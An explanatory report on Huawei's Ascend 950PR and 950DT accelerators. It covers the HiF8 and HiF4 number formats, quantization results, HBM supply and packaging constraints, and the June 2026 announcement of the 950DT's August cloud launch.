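Xu said that HiF8 has a precision "close to FP16" and an efficiency comparable with FP8. The precision claim is wrong if taken literally. Rounding to FP16 changes an ordinary number by at most 0.05 percent, while rounding to HiF8 can change it by 6 percent near 1 and by 20 percent where the mantissa has one bit. HiF8 does nearly match FP16's range, covering 38 powers of two compared with 40.

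The claim is easier to defend if it refers to model performance. No chip could run HiF8 in 2024, so Luo, Zhang and colleagues simulated it by rounding wider numbers to HiF8 values. They trained language models of up to 13 billion parameters and compared them with FP16 versions. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached a perplexity of 8.74 with HiF8 and 8.71 with FP16, and a GPT-3 model of the same size reached 12.54 with HiF8 and 12.62 with FP16. These runs used at most 21 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model needs.

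Converting finished models was riskier. LLaMA-65B's perplexity barely changed, from 3.13 to 3.16, but OPT-66B's jumped from 7.74 to 106.9, which makes a model useless. Using a separate scale for each matrix brought it back to 8.16, and SmoothQuant, which shifts outliers from the activations into the weights, brought it to 7.92.

A later Huawei study, *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (Zhao, Zhen et al., 2026), explains part of the weakness. It found that most weights of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter Chinese model, lie between 2⁻⁹ and 2⁻⁵ in size. HiF8 has only one or two mantissa bits in that range. Without scaling, it reproduced the weights about as poorly as E5M2 and less accurately than E4M3. Multiplying the weights by 64 would move most of them to between 1/8 and 2, where HiF8 has three mantissa bits. With suitable scaling, the study found HiF8 about as accurate as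 MXFP8.

They also compared whole models with their BF16 versions. With simple rounding, Qwen3-8B kept 99.7 percent of its average score in HiF8, 100.0 percent in MXFP8 and 100.2 percent in INT8. The figures for openPangu-7B were 97.8, 98.6 and 99.5 percent. SmoothQuant raised the HiF8 figure to 100.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and 101.4 percent for openPangu-7B. Scores above 100 percent are probably noise, since rounding adds no knowledge. HiF8 can thus come close to 16-bit quality, but it may need scaling or smoothing, and it has no clear advantage over MXFP8 for inference.

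The efficiency claim fits the specifications. HiF8 uses eight bits per number, and Huawei rates the 950 at the same speed in HiF8 as in FP8. HiF8's wide range may also save some work in training. In the 2024 simulations, the software needed to find the largest number in each matrix only once every ten steps to keep the scales up to date, though these simulations cannot show how fast a chip would be.

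### Four-bit experiments on Ascend

Huawei has also developed a four-bit format, HiF4, which Xu promised for the Ascend 960. Each block of 64 numbers shares an eight-bit scale. Within the block, each group of eight numbers and each group of four has an extra bit that can double its values. Including the scales, HiF4 uses 4.5 bits per number, the same as Nvidia's NVFP4, in which 16 numbers share a more precise scale. Most Ascend research on four-bit models compares HiF4 and NVFP4 with MXFP4, the only one of the three that Huawei announced for the 950DT.

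In inference tests by Zhao and colleagues, MXFP4 usually scored lowest. When they rounded both weights and activations to four bits without correction, Qwen3-8B kept 89.8 percent of its BF16 score in MXFP4, 96.5 percent in HiF4 and 97.1 percent in NVFP4. openPangu-7B kept 91.4, 97.0 and 94.3 percent, respectively. When they also stored the KV cache in four bits, openPangu-7B lost more than 60 percent of its score in MXFP4 and 11 to 14 percent in HiF4. This is a serious limitation for a decode chip, because the KV cache makes up much of the data it reads.

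Much larger models seem to tolerate four bits better. Luo, Huang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 64 Ascend 910B chips that simulated HiF4. It averaged 86.4 on ten benchmarks in HiF4 and 85.4 in BF16. LongCat, which has 560 billion parameters, scored 81.8 in HiF4 and 81.3 in BF16. These gains suggest that differences of a point mean little here. The comparison did not include MXFP4.

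Better software may reduce MXFP4's disadvantage against NVFP4. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) introduces two changes to how the numbers are scaled, which cut the average disadvantage from 10 percent to less than 1 percent.

Training in four bits is harder because rounding errors in the gradients add up. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes training three models from scratch on 50 billion tokens each, with 77 to 96 percent of the computation in simulated four-bit formats. The training ran on a cluster of 512 Ascend 910B3 chips, which did the actual arithmetic in BF16. The table shows each model's increase in loss over BF16 and the change in its average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

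| Model | Loss, MXFP4 | Loss, NVFP4 | Loss, HiF4 | Accuracy, MXFP4 | Accuracy, NVFP4 | Accuracy, HiF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | +1.75% | +1.26% | +1.25% | −1.59 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| Llama3-8B | +1.44% | +0.99% | +0.85% | −0.71 | −1.29 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | +1.55% | +0.99% | +0.88% | −1.21 | −0.91 | −1.18 |

To reach those results, HiF4 needed only a Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers before rounding so that outliers spread out. MXFP4 also needed a modified scaling rule and random rounding of the gradients. These steps run in higher precision and use up some of the time that four-bit arithmetic saves. Without any of them, HiF4's loss on the smallest model was 1.55 percent above BF16's, still lower than MXFP4's with all three.

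*Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) reports training a 16-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens with Nvidia chips. Compared with BF16 training, the loss was 0.29 percent higher with FP8 and 0.61 percent higher with MXFP4. These results are not directly comparable with those on Ascend because the models and training methods differ, but they suggest that moving from eight bits to four roughly doubles the increase in loss.

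Training in FP8 for fifty billion tokens may be too short a test to reveal problems. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes switching an eight-billion-parameter version to FP8 late in its training on Nvidia hardware. Throughput rose by 26 percent and training looked stable at first, but after another 300 billion tokens the loss had risen so much that the developers reversed the switch.

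Some newer measurements come from an actual Ascend 950PR. *EFQ-Softmax* (Han, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses attention, where faster four-bit multiplication leaves the vector cores with a growing share of the work. Normally, a vector core computes an exponential for every score in 16 or 32 bits, then rounds it to one of MXFP4's eight non-negative values. *EFQ-Softmax* skips the exponential and derives the four-bit code by shifting, scaling and rounding the score. This cut the vector cores' time for the step by 40 percent on average, for sequences of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. That saving applies only to this step, not to the whole model. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.677 on seven tasks, against 0.675 with ordinary MXFP4, so the shortcut did not reduce accuracy.

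### Why FP8 mattered commercially

Huawei's customers wanted to run DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek had built them around FP8. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model trained with most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, while sensitive parts such as attention stayed in wider formats. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open large model had used FP8 for training before. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's work, reports an error of less than 0.25 percent relative to BF16 in such tests.

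DeepSeek also released the finished weights in FP8. At one byte per parameter, V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB, which fits in the memory of six 910Cs. Converted to BF16, they would need eleven, before counting the KV cache. The other choice was to convert the model to INT8, as Zuo and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1. A customer with Nvidia's H100s could use the published weights without converting them.

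In August 2025, a month before Xu's speech, DeepSeek released V3.1 and said its "UE8M0 FP8" format was meant for Chinese chips that would soon come out, The Decoder reported. Investors took this as an endorsement of Chinese chipmakers, whose shares rose sharply, according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*. Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) argued that the market had misunderstood the remark. UE8M0 refers to the power-of-two scale used in the MX formats, which is an unsigned number with eight exponent bits and no mantissa. DeepSeek did not name a manufacturer in its remark, but MXFP8 on the Ascend 950 uses this kind of scale.

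DeepSeek has since moved part of its models to four bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adapting the expert weights, which make up most of a mixture-of-experts model, to FP4 during the later stages of training. The training software rounds each weight to FP4, then expands it to FP8 for the calculation. The expansion normally loses nothing, because E4M3 has two more exponent bits than FP4 and can absorb the differences between the scales of neighboring blocks. When the model generates text, it uses the FP4 weights directly, in blocks of 32 as in MXFP4. Compared with FP8, this nearly halves the amount of expert-weight data that a decode chip has to read from memory.

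## How Huawei tried to get round the HBM and packaging bottleneck

Shorter number formats reduce the data a chip has to read, but Huawei still needed fast memory, and its stockpile of foreign HBM was running out. It designed two types of memory for the Ascend 950 and reserved the faster one for the 950DT.

Some reports credit Huawei with breaking through a "packaging bottleneck". The phrase can refer to stacking DRAM dies to make HBM, which is China's main difficulty, or to mounting the finished stacks beside the logic die.

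### From DRAM wafer to finished package

HBM gets its high bandwidth from its many data wires, because a memory's bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the speed of each. A chip of GDDR, the usual memory for graphics cards, has 32 data wires, while an HBM stack has one or two thousand, according to 虎嗅网's *存力接棒算力，HBM为什么“脱颖而出”？* (2026), a Chinese guide to the technology.

It takes five main steps to turn DRAM wafers into the memory of an AI accelerator:

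1. The memory maker etches deep holes into the wafer and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry data and power between the layers of the stack.
2. It glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds away the back until the silicon is about 50 micrometers thick, less than a tenth of its original thickness.
3. It cuts the wafer into dies and discards the faulty ones.
4. It piles the good dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Tiny solder balls called microbumps connect the vias of neighboring dies.
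5. A packaging company places the finished stacks and the logic dies side by side on an interposer and attaches the interposer to a substrate, the small board at the bottom of the package. TSMC's version of this process is called CoWoS, as SK hynix explains.

Manufacturers differ most in how they stack the memory dies. SK Hynix melts the solder in all the layers at once and then fills the gaps with resin. Samsung and Micron, the American memory maker, heat and press the dies together one layer at a time. 虎嗅网 says SK Hynix's method gives better yield and cooling, and that patents and special materials prevent the other two from copying it.

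A stack with more dies holds more data but has to fit into the same height. To make a 48 GB stack of 16 dies, SK Hynix had to roughly halve the thickness of the dies, the gaps between them and the spacing of the bumps, according to ServeTheHome, a server hardware site.

Small failure rates also compound. If each of 12 bonding steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of the stacks will work (0.99¹²). At 97 percent per step, only 69 percent will, and each failure can ruin a dozen good dies.

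The memory must be mounted right next to the logic die, because the wires that connect them on a silicon interposer are about one micrometer wide and have to be short. These wires leave the logic die at its edges, and Epoch AI points out that a die twice as wide has four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for connecting memory.

### Where Chinese suppliers fall short

Three companies supply nearly all of the world's HBM. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) cites estimates by the market researcher Counterpoint that SK Hynix had about 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. These shares add up to about 100 percent, so any Chinese share is too small to show in the rounded figures.

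CXMT is the closest to joining the established HBM makers. In October 2025, the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. The established makers were already preparing to mass-produce HBM4, which is two generations later if HBM3E counts as a generation. Analysts put CXMT three to four years behind them.

CXMT made the samples on a 16 nm process, while the DRAM dies in leading HBM use 11 to 12 nm processes, which fit more memory into the same area. DIGITIMES said CXMT's yield was below that of the best producers, but also cited reports that it was only slightly lower than Samsung's. A good yield on samples does not guarantee a good yield in volume production.

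Export controls on equipment make it harder for CXMT to catch up. Epoch AI lists the machines that stacking requires, who makes them and whether controls restrict their sale to China:

| Step | Main toolmakers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research only |
| Lining and filling the vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
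| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Slightly |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Gluing wafers to carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies without solder | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Chinese companies can buy the machines that join the layers of an HBM stack and the machines that inspect the result. They have more trouble getting the machines that make the vias that every stack needs.

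China is in a stronger position on mounting HBM stacks. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly and packaging to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Mounting gets riskier as packages grow, because one bad connection can ruin all the logic and memory inside, but Huawei's suppliers had already put eight HBM stacks into each of several hundred thousand 910Cs. However, Huawei was about to run out of stacks to mount.

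### Two memories for one die

In his September 2025 speech, Xu described HiBL 1.0, the memory for the 950PR, and HiZQ 2.0, the memory for the 950DT, as "proprietary HBMs". He said HiBL 1.0 would be more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E but gave no prices. Tom's Hardware considered the claim of in-house HBM bold because HBM supply and packaging had arguably become the biggest constraint on AI accelerators.

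"Proprietary" tells a buyer who designed the memory, not who made it. Xu named no manufacturer for either product.

Prefill makes little use of fast memory, so every 950PR that Huawei sells with cheaper memory leaves more of the scarce, faster kind for 950DTs. Xu added that prefill and recommendation systems also don't need very large amounts of memory on the chip if the system has several layers of memory, because data the chip doesn't need immediately can be stored in a slower layer.

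Huawei can also save DRAM by making the 96 GB version of the 950DT instead of the 144 GB one. The DRAM in two 144 GB chips would be enough for three 96 GB chips. Both versions have 4 TB/s of bandwidth, but the 96 GB version has room only for smaller models or fewer users. Epoch AI assumes that all 950DTs shipping in 2026 are 96 GB versions.

### Is the 950PR's memory really HBM?

Epoch AI doubts that HiBL 1.0 is HBM and thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones and laptops.

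One of its reasons is supply. When Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, CXMT was making large quantities of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips.

The other is a photograph that supposedly shows a 950PR. It has two compute dies in the center, with what look like input and output dies beside them and large modules above and below. Epoch AI argues that if those modules are the memory, they are too far from the compute dies to be HBM. An HBM stack needs many short wires, while LPDDR uses far fewer, faster wires and can sit farther away.

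Huawei's specifications also fit this explanation. The 950PR comes with either 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s or 112 GB at 1.4 TB/s. Both capacity and bandwidth drop by exactly an eighth, which suggests that the full version has eight equal units of memory, each with 16 GB and 200 GB/s, and that the smaller version uses seven. (A multiple of eight would work too.)

Each Samsung HBM stack in the older 910C also holds 16 GB, but it delivers 400 GB/s. It would be odd for Huawei to design a new HBM that is half as fast. A conventional stack has 1,024 data wires, so each wire would have to carry only 1.6 gigabits per second (Gb/s). LPDDR5 runs at 6.4 Gb/s per wire, so 256 wires would supply 205 GB/s, almost exactly the bandwidth required for each unit.

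Epoch AI does not rule out a custom memory, which could produce the same figures. If CXMT is the only supplier and Huawei the only customer, they have little reason to follow an industry standard and may have developed something between ordinary DRAM and HBM. Tom's Hardware called HiBL 1.0 "HBM-like" when Huawei announced it. The photograph is the weakest part of the case because its origin is uncertain. The supply argument is stronger, and together with the low bandwidth it makes standard HBM unlikely.

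Memory this fast does not require HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which Epoch AI considers the closest Nvidia equivalent of the 950PR, gets 1.6 TB/s from GDDR7. So Huawei probably found a way round the HBM shortage for the 950PR by accepting half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

### Does the 950DT get round the packaging bottleneck?

The 950DT needs 2.5 times as much bandwidth as the 950PR, which makes HBM much harder to avoid. But on December 5, 2026, the Chinese investor site 中财网 reported in a headline that Huawei's own HBM had overcome the packaging and testing bottleneck (*华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速*).

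The item says that the Ascend 950 series already uses this memory, which it describes as having 64 channels, a 4,096-bit interface and five wafers joined by hybrid bonding. Those specifications come from a research design that Huawei is due to present in February 2027. The item bases its broader conclusions on a report from an institution it doesn't name.

The mix-up may have started with the first news of the research design. On November 25, 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) described the design and immediately afterwards discussed the memory of the 950PR and 950DT, without saying that the design and this memory were the same. Ten days later, 中财网 treated them as one product.

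Its text also doesn't support its headline. According to the unnamed institution, the design reduces the need for advanced lithography by using hybrid bonding, a more demanding form of packaging. A company that adopted the design would therefore depend more on packaging.

Xu made no claim in his speech about avoiding the packaging bottleneck. The official English text says the two HBMs will be "separately packaged with the Ascend 950 Die", by which he evidently meant that Huawei packages the die with one memory or the other, since he went on to explain that the two pairings result in two chips, the 950PR and the 950DT. The phrase could be misread to mean that the memory has its own package.

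Epoch AI expects the 950DT to use real HBM, either smuggled or made by CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker. It reasons that a memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s requires HBM3 or newer. The Samsung stacks that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 were mostly older 16 GB HBM2E, which suits the 910C but not the 950DT.

The two memory sizes support this view. A manufacturer can change an HBM stack's capacity by adding or removing dies without changing its interface width, so the bandwidth stays the same. The 950DT's 144 GB and 96 GB versions both have 4 TB/s of bandwidth, and their three-to-two capacity ratio matches stacks of 12 and eight dies. On the 950PR, by contrast, the version with less memory also has less bandwidth.

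Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT has room for four HBM stacks. Each would hold 36 GB or 24 GB, and with 1,024 wires per stack, each wire would have to carry 7.8 Gb/s. The HBM3 standard allows at most 6.4 Gb/s per wire, which would give four stacks only 3.3 TB/s. Huawei would therefore need memory faster than standard HBM3, and CXMT's 2025 samples would be too slow if they ran at the standard speed. Six stacks would be easier to supply because each would hold only 24 GB or 16 GB and need 5.2 Gb/s per wire.

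An analyst on X has described another possibility, in which the 950DT's memory sits on an organic substrate, a laminated board with coarser wiring than a silicon interposer. Fewer wires would fit, so the DRAM would have to run faster. For example, if Huawei halved the 4,096 wires of four conventional stacks, each remaining wire would have to carry 15.6 Gb/s.

Chinese engineers can reach such speeds, at least in research. 李 (2026) reports in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* that CXMT is due to present an interface for LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power memory, that runs at 17.6 Gb/s per wire. But Huawei would have needed this memory in volume by September 2026, when it began renting out the Ascend 950, and a post on X is too little evidence that it had enough.

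Reports about Huawei's next chip also suggest that the company still depends on conventional HBM. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins of Samsung* (Faisal, 2026) says Huawei has told some clients that the chip will rely mostly on Korean HBM brought in through unofficial channels. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, says Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM. They could hardly do that unless the chip accepted stacks from other makers.

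The 950DT therefore most likely uses HBM on an interposer, like the 910C, though this is inferred from specifications and supply estimates. To confirm it, someone would have to cut open a 950DT, look for a silicon interposer, count the memory stacks and read the markings on the dies. TechInsights identified the foreign memory in the 910C by taking chips apart.

### The bonded memory Huawei will present in February 2027

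The November 23, 2026 draft program for the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), one of the main events for chip designers, includes four papers from Huawei, according to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026). On February 16, 2027, a team from Shenzhen will present one of them, which describes a custom HBM with built-in memory controllers.

The design has 4,096 data wires in 64 channels, twice as many of each as the HBM4 standard, as すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) points out. Huawei has doubled the number of channels and kept the standard's 64 wires in each.

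Extra wires allow a company to use slower DRAM. At the same conference, Samsung will present an HBM4E stack that runs at 17 Gb/s per wire and 4.35 TB/s in total. Huawei's design would match that total at 8.5 Gb/s per wire. Its actual speed, capacity and power consumption are still unknown.

TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes the design as having twice the "data-pin density" of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. The published figures show that it has twice as many data pins as HBM4. Density also depends on the area of the stack, which Huawei has not disclosed.

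To fit so many connections, Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly instead of with solder. The pads can be much smaller and closer together than microbumps, and the finished stack is thinner, but the surfaces have to be extremely flat, clean and well aligned. SK Hynix expects to need hybrid bonding on a large scale only for HBM4E or HBM5, according to 王.

Huawei also bonds entire wafers before cutting them up, whereas conventional HBM makers cut first and stack only the dies that work. Whole-wafer bonding requires fewer alignments, and export controls don't cover the bonding machines. However, Huawei can't keep bad dies out of the stacks. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer worked and faults occurred at random, only 59 percent of five-layer stacks would contain no bad dies (0.9⁵). At 80 percent, the figure would be 33 percent. Spare memory cells can make some faulty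 DRAM dies usable, but a very high share of the dies on each wafer still has to work.

Chinese companies have some relevant experience. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, and CXMT will present a DDR5 memory chip made of bonded wafers at ISSCC. Chinese demand for the equipment is also growing. Besi, the leading maker of machines for hybrid bonding of individual dies, earned about 27 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. But a five-layer stack also needs vias through its middle layers, and the machines for filling vias are under export controls.

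The built-in memory controllers could make the processor more efficient. These circuits, which schedule reads and writes, normally take up space on the logic die. Nvidia plans to move some of them into the base die of its own custom HBM. It claims this will provide 25 percent more area for computing, 30 percent more bandwidth than HBM4E and 15 percent lower memory power consumption. Space on the logic die is especially valuable to Huawei because SMIC's process packs transistors less densely than TSMC's.

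Huawei must already have working samples because, as 李 explains, ISSCC accepts only designs that their developers have built in silicon and measured. Such samples are still far from mass production, where yield, cost and a steady supply matter more than how well a few good samples perform. According to Faisal, Bloomberg said it was unclear how far Huawei has put the design into practice.

Huawei has announced nothing that ties this design to the 950DT, and 王 writes that it is unclear whether they are related. The timing doesn't rule out a connection, since companies often use ISSCC to present chips that are already on sale.

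The 950DT is unlikely to use a single stack, though. One stack with 4,096 wires could supply the chip's 4 TB/s at 7.8 Gb/s per wire, but it would have to hold 144 GB in five layers, or about 29 GB per layer. That is seven times the capacity of the 4 GB die that CXMT will present at the conference. If one of the five layers contains the controllers instead of DRAM, the others would have to hold even more. Eight stacks would need only 3.6 GB per layer, but each wire would then carry just 1 Gb/s, and Huawei would have little reason to build such a wide interface.

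## June 2026: Huawei says the chip will reach its cloud in August

Chen Lin, a Huawei vice president who heads the company's cloud business in China, gave a new date for the 950DT on June 5, 2026, at INSPIRE, a Huawei Cloud conference in Shanghai. The blog post *Huawei Ascend 950DT* (2026), which has the fullest English translation of his words, quotes him as saying the chip "will be officially launched on Huawei Cloud in August".

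In its press release on the conference, Huawei (2026) announced cluster services, software for AI agents and programs for four industries, but did not mention the 950DT or August. The Chinese news sites Guancha and Mydrivers reported the date, and English-language outlets then summarized their reports.

### Chen's claims for the chip

According to TrendForce, Chen said the 950DT had much more vector computing power, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth than the previous generation and supported FP8 natively. None of the reports quotes him giving figures for these gains.

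According to Huawei's specifications, the 950DT has much faster links between chips than the 910C but only 25 percent more memory bandwidth. TrendForce describes a larger increase in memory bandwidth, from 1.6 to 4 TB/s, but it compares the 950DT with the 950PR, a chip of the same generation.

Chen also said the chip is easier to program and better suited to autonomous driving. TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* quotes him as saying that Huawei wants to move from "usable" chips to a full set of hardware and software that is "easy to use". The new SIMT mode makes it plausible that the chip is easier to program, at least for programmers who know Nvidia's CUDA.

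His most widely repeated promise, a new generation every year with double the computing power, was already Huawei's policy. PhoneArena's *Despite U.S. restrictions, Huawei still has big AI plans* quotes Xu saying in 2025 that Huawei would generally "follow a 1-year release cycle and double compute with each release".

The 950DT has more than double the 910C's computing power only when its MXFP4 speed is compared with the 910C's FP16 speed. For customers who train in 16-bit formats, each 950DT would have a lower peak speed than a 910C, although faster links may make up for some of the difference in a large cluster.

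### Why Chen was talking to carmakers

Chen gave the opening speech at the conference's forum on smart cars, according to Huanqiu's *华为云智能驾驶云解决方案发布* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report doesn't mention the 950DT, but its figures for Huawei's car customers match the ones TechRadar reports alongside the chip announcement. Chen probably gave the figures and announced the chip in the same speech.

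Carmakers need to do a lot of model training, one of the two jobs Huawei designed the 950DT for. They train driver-assistance models on short clips of driving. Huanqiu reports that developers now improve these models daily instead of weekly. Huawei Cloud says a driving service it introduced at the forum can produce up to 300,000 clips a day for this training.

Chen told the audience that a shortage of computing power and rising memory costs were making training more expensive. His answer was a stable supply of computing power and a predictable schedule of upgrades, according to ForkLog's *Huawei Pledges to Double AI Chip Performance Annually*. An August date for the 950DT fits that pitch because carmakers can plan their next training runs around it.

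More than 30 carmakers and suppliers work closely with Huawei Cloud, though some use it for connected cars, manufacturing or expansion abroad. Chen named Changan and Yinwang as two that develop driver-assistance models on its Ascend service. He said they had solved the problem of keeping long training runs stable on 10,000-card clusters. Yinwang is hardly an independent customer, since it develops Huawei's Qiankun driver-assistance system. One of its engineers told the forum that 1.7 million vehicles had the system and that training on very large clusters could resume within ten minutes of a failure.

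Chen also said that customers were using more than 100,000 Ascend cards through Huawei Cloud to improve their driver-assistance algorithms. That figure covers cards already in use in June, not orders or forecasts for the 950DT. Most were presumably from the 910 series, because even the 950PR had been on sale for less than three months. Huawei shipped about 812,000 accelerator cards in 2025, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited in Tencent Technology's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), so these customers were using the equivalent of about an eighth of that year's shipments.

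Huawei's press release contains a similar number, but it is an upper limit for a service, not a count of installed chips. Huawei says its AI Cluster Service supports clusters of "over 100,000 cards" with up to 200 EFLOPS, or about 2 PFLOPS per card. No 910C comes close to that, but it matches the 950DT's MXFP4 rating and is not far above the 950PR's. Huawei therefore seems to have calculated the limit for Ascend 950 chips doing four-bit arithmetic, although it named neither the chip nor the format.

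TechRadar adds that more than two million vehicles with driving assistance and 60 million connected vehicles use Huawei Cloud every day. A car doesn't need an AI accelerator to connect to a cloud service, so these totals are a poor measure of demand for Ascend chips.

### How the August date changed in the retelling

ForkLog and TrendForce stayed close to Chen's words. ForkLog wrote that the chip would officially launch on Huawei Cloud in August, and TrendForce wrote that Huawei planned to deploy it there that month.

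Other outlets described a two-stage launch. HuaweiCentral's *Huawei Confirms Ascend 950DT Chip for August Launch with Fourth Quarter Deployment* reported a debut in August and "actual deployment" by the fourth quarter. *Huawei to Unveil New Ascend 950DT AI Processor in August* reported a "dedicated event" in August and a commercial release in the fourth quarter.

The translated quotation supports only the simpler version. Chen said the chip would launch on Huawei Cloud but mentioned no event or second stage. Even *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, the post with the quotation, adds broader commercial use in the fourth quarter, but in its own words, not Chen's. These reports most likely combined the new date with the later one from Xu's 2025 roadmap. HuaweiCentral's version also gets the order wrong, since Huawei has to deploy a chip in its data centers before anyone can use it through the cloud.

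Chen did not say whether "officially launched" meant a paid service open to everyone or a first installation for selected customers.

TrendForce's headline says that Huawei "brings forward" the 950DT. That is true of cloud access, but Chen did not say that customers could buy the chip earlier. *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, an article from September 2026, says Huawei still plans to deliver the 950DT in the fourth quarter, so Xu's date and Chen's could both be right.

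### Renting out the chip before selling it

Customers who buy an accelerator from Huawei install it in their own data centers and decide what runs on it. Huawei keeps the accelerators in its cloud and rents out computing time on them, so cloud customers don't need a building, power supply or cooling, but they depend on Huawei for capacity and price.

A cloud service can start small, which helps a company that is short of chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the main product Huawei planned to build from the 950DT, takes 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets at full size. Huawei could open a cloud service with far fewer, and the chips for one full-size SuperPoD could instead serve dozens of cloud customers.

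A shared pool also leaves fewer chips idle. If a carmaker buys 1,000 accelerators and uses them half the time, the other half of their capacity is lost, whereas a cloud provider can rent those hours to someone else. Huawei says the scheduling software it presented at the conference raises utilization by more than 30 percent. If so, 1,000 chips would do the work of 1,300 without it. Zhou Yuefeng, the head of Huawei Cloud, made a more general case for sharing in China Daily's *Huawei Cloud champions public cloud as key to AI* (2026), arguing that the public cloud suits a trend toward efficiency through scale. (He has an obvious interest in saying so.)

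Software is another reason to begin in the cloud, because a new chip design is likely to expose new faults in CANN. In its own data centers, Huawei can monitor the chips, change the software and replace bad cards without sending engineers to dozens of customers. It had taken this approach with CloudMatrix384, which was already in large-scale service at a data center in Wuhu in April 2025, according to Tencent Technology, about a month after Huawei launched the SuperPoD it is based on.

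But Huawei has good reasons not to keep the chips for itself for long. Its cloud business brought in 32.2 billion yuan (roughly $4.5 billion) in 2025, down 3.5 percent from the year before and less than 4 percent of the company's revenue. AI chip sales brought in $7.5 billion, which Huawei expected to rise to about $12 billion in 2026. Selling a chip also brings in the money at once rather than over years of rent. In September 2026, Wang Tao, then Huawei's rotating chairman, repeated that the company's AI strategy was to make money from hardware, and said it would offer computing power both online and in customers' own data centers.

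In the reported remarks, Chen gave no reason for starting with the cloud. The shortage of chips is a plausible explanation, but a company with plenty of chips and unfinished software might also start there.

### What Huawei left out

The reports of Chen's speech give neither a price for a card or an hour of computing time nor the number of 950DTs Huawei would install by August. The launch could therefore have meant a few servers or tens of thousands of chips. In September, TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) repeated a card price that Reuters had attributed to unnamed sources.

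Chen also did not say where the chip would be available. Huawei Cloud has 34 regions worldwide and large computing clusters in Gui'an, Wuhu and Inner Mongolia, and customers outside China could not tell from the announcement whether the August date applied to them. The paid service opened to overseas customers two months after it opened to Chinese ones.

Huawei had published the chip's main specifications with Xu's speech nine months earlier, although WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) said it had not. The article correctly noted the lack of customer deployments. It was still unclear which version of the chip Huawei Cloud would offer, which matters to customers because the smallest 950DT has a third less memory than the one Xu described.

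The largest gap in Huawei's announcement was measured performance. In the press release, Huawei said its AI Cluster Service takes less than 10 milliseconds to generate a token and produces five million tokens per second from 1,000 cards, or 5,000 per card. If both figures applied at once, each card would serve about 50 users at 100 tokens per second each. Zuo and colleagues got 538 tokens per second from a 910-series chip when they limited the wait to 15 milliseconds, so 5,000 would be more than nine times as many under a stricter limit. But Huawei did not name the chip or the model, or say whether the total included prompt tokens, which take much less computation to process. An older chip could reach the same speed with a small enough model.

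Four days after the speech, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) published an outside analysis, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, that examined an inference trace from the 950DT. A trace is a timed record of the operations a chip carries out while it runs a model, and it can show where the chip loses time. The existence of this trace suggests that Huawei had working 950DTs by early June, but it can't replace a benchmark of the cloud service, which did not exist yet.

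### The forecast that DeepSeek V4.2 would arrive with the chip

Several reports linked the August date to a new DeepSeek model. TrendForce attributes this forecast to Mydrivers, which expected DeepSeek V4.1 in June and thought V4.2 could follow as early as August, with DeepSeek among the first companies to deploy the 950DT. None of the reports says the forecast came from Chen, and TrendForce cites no announcement from DeepSeek.

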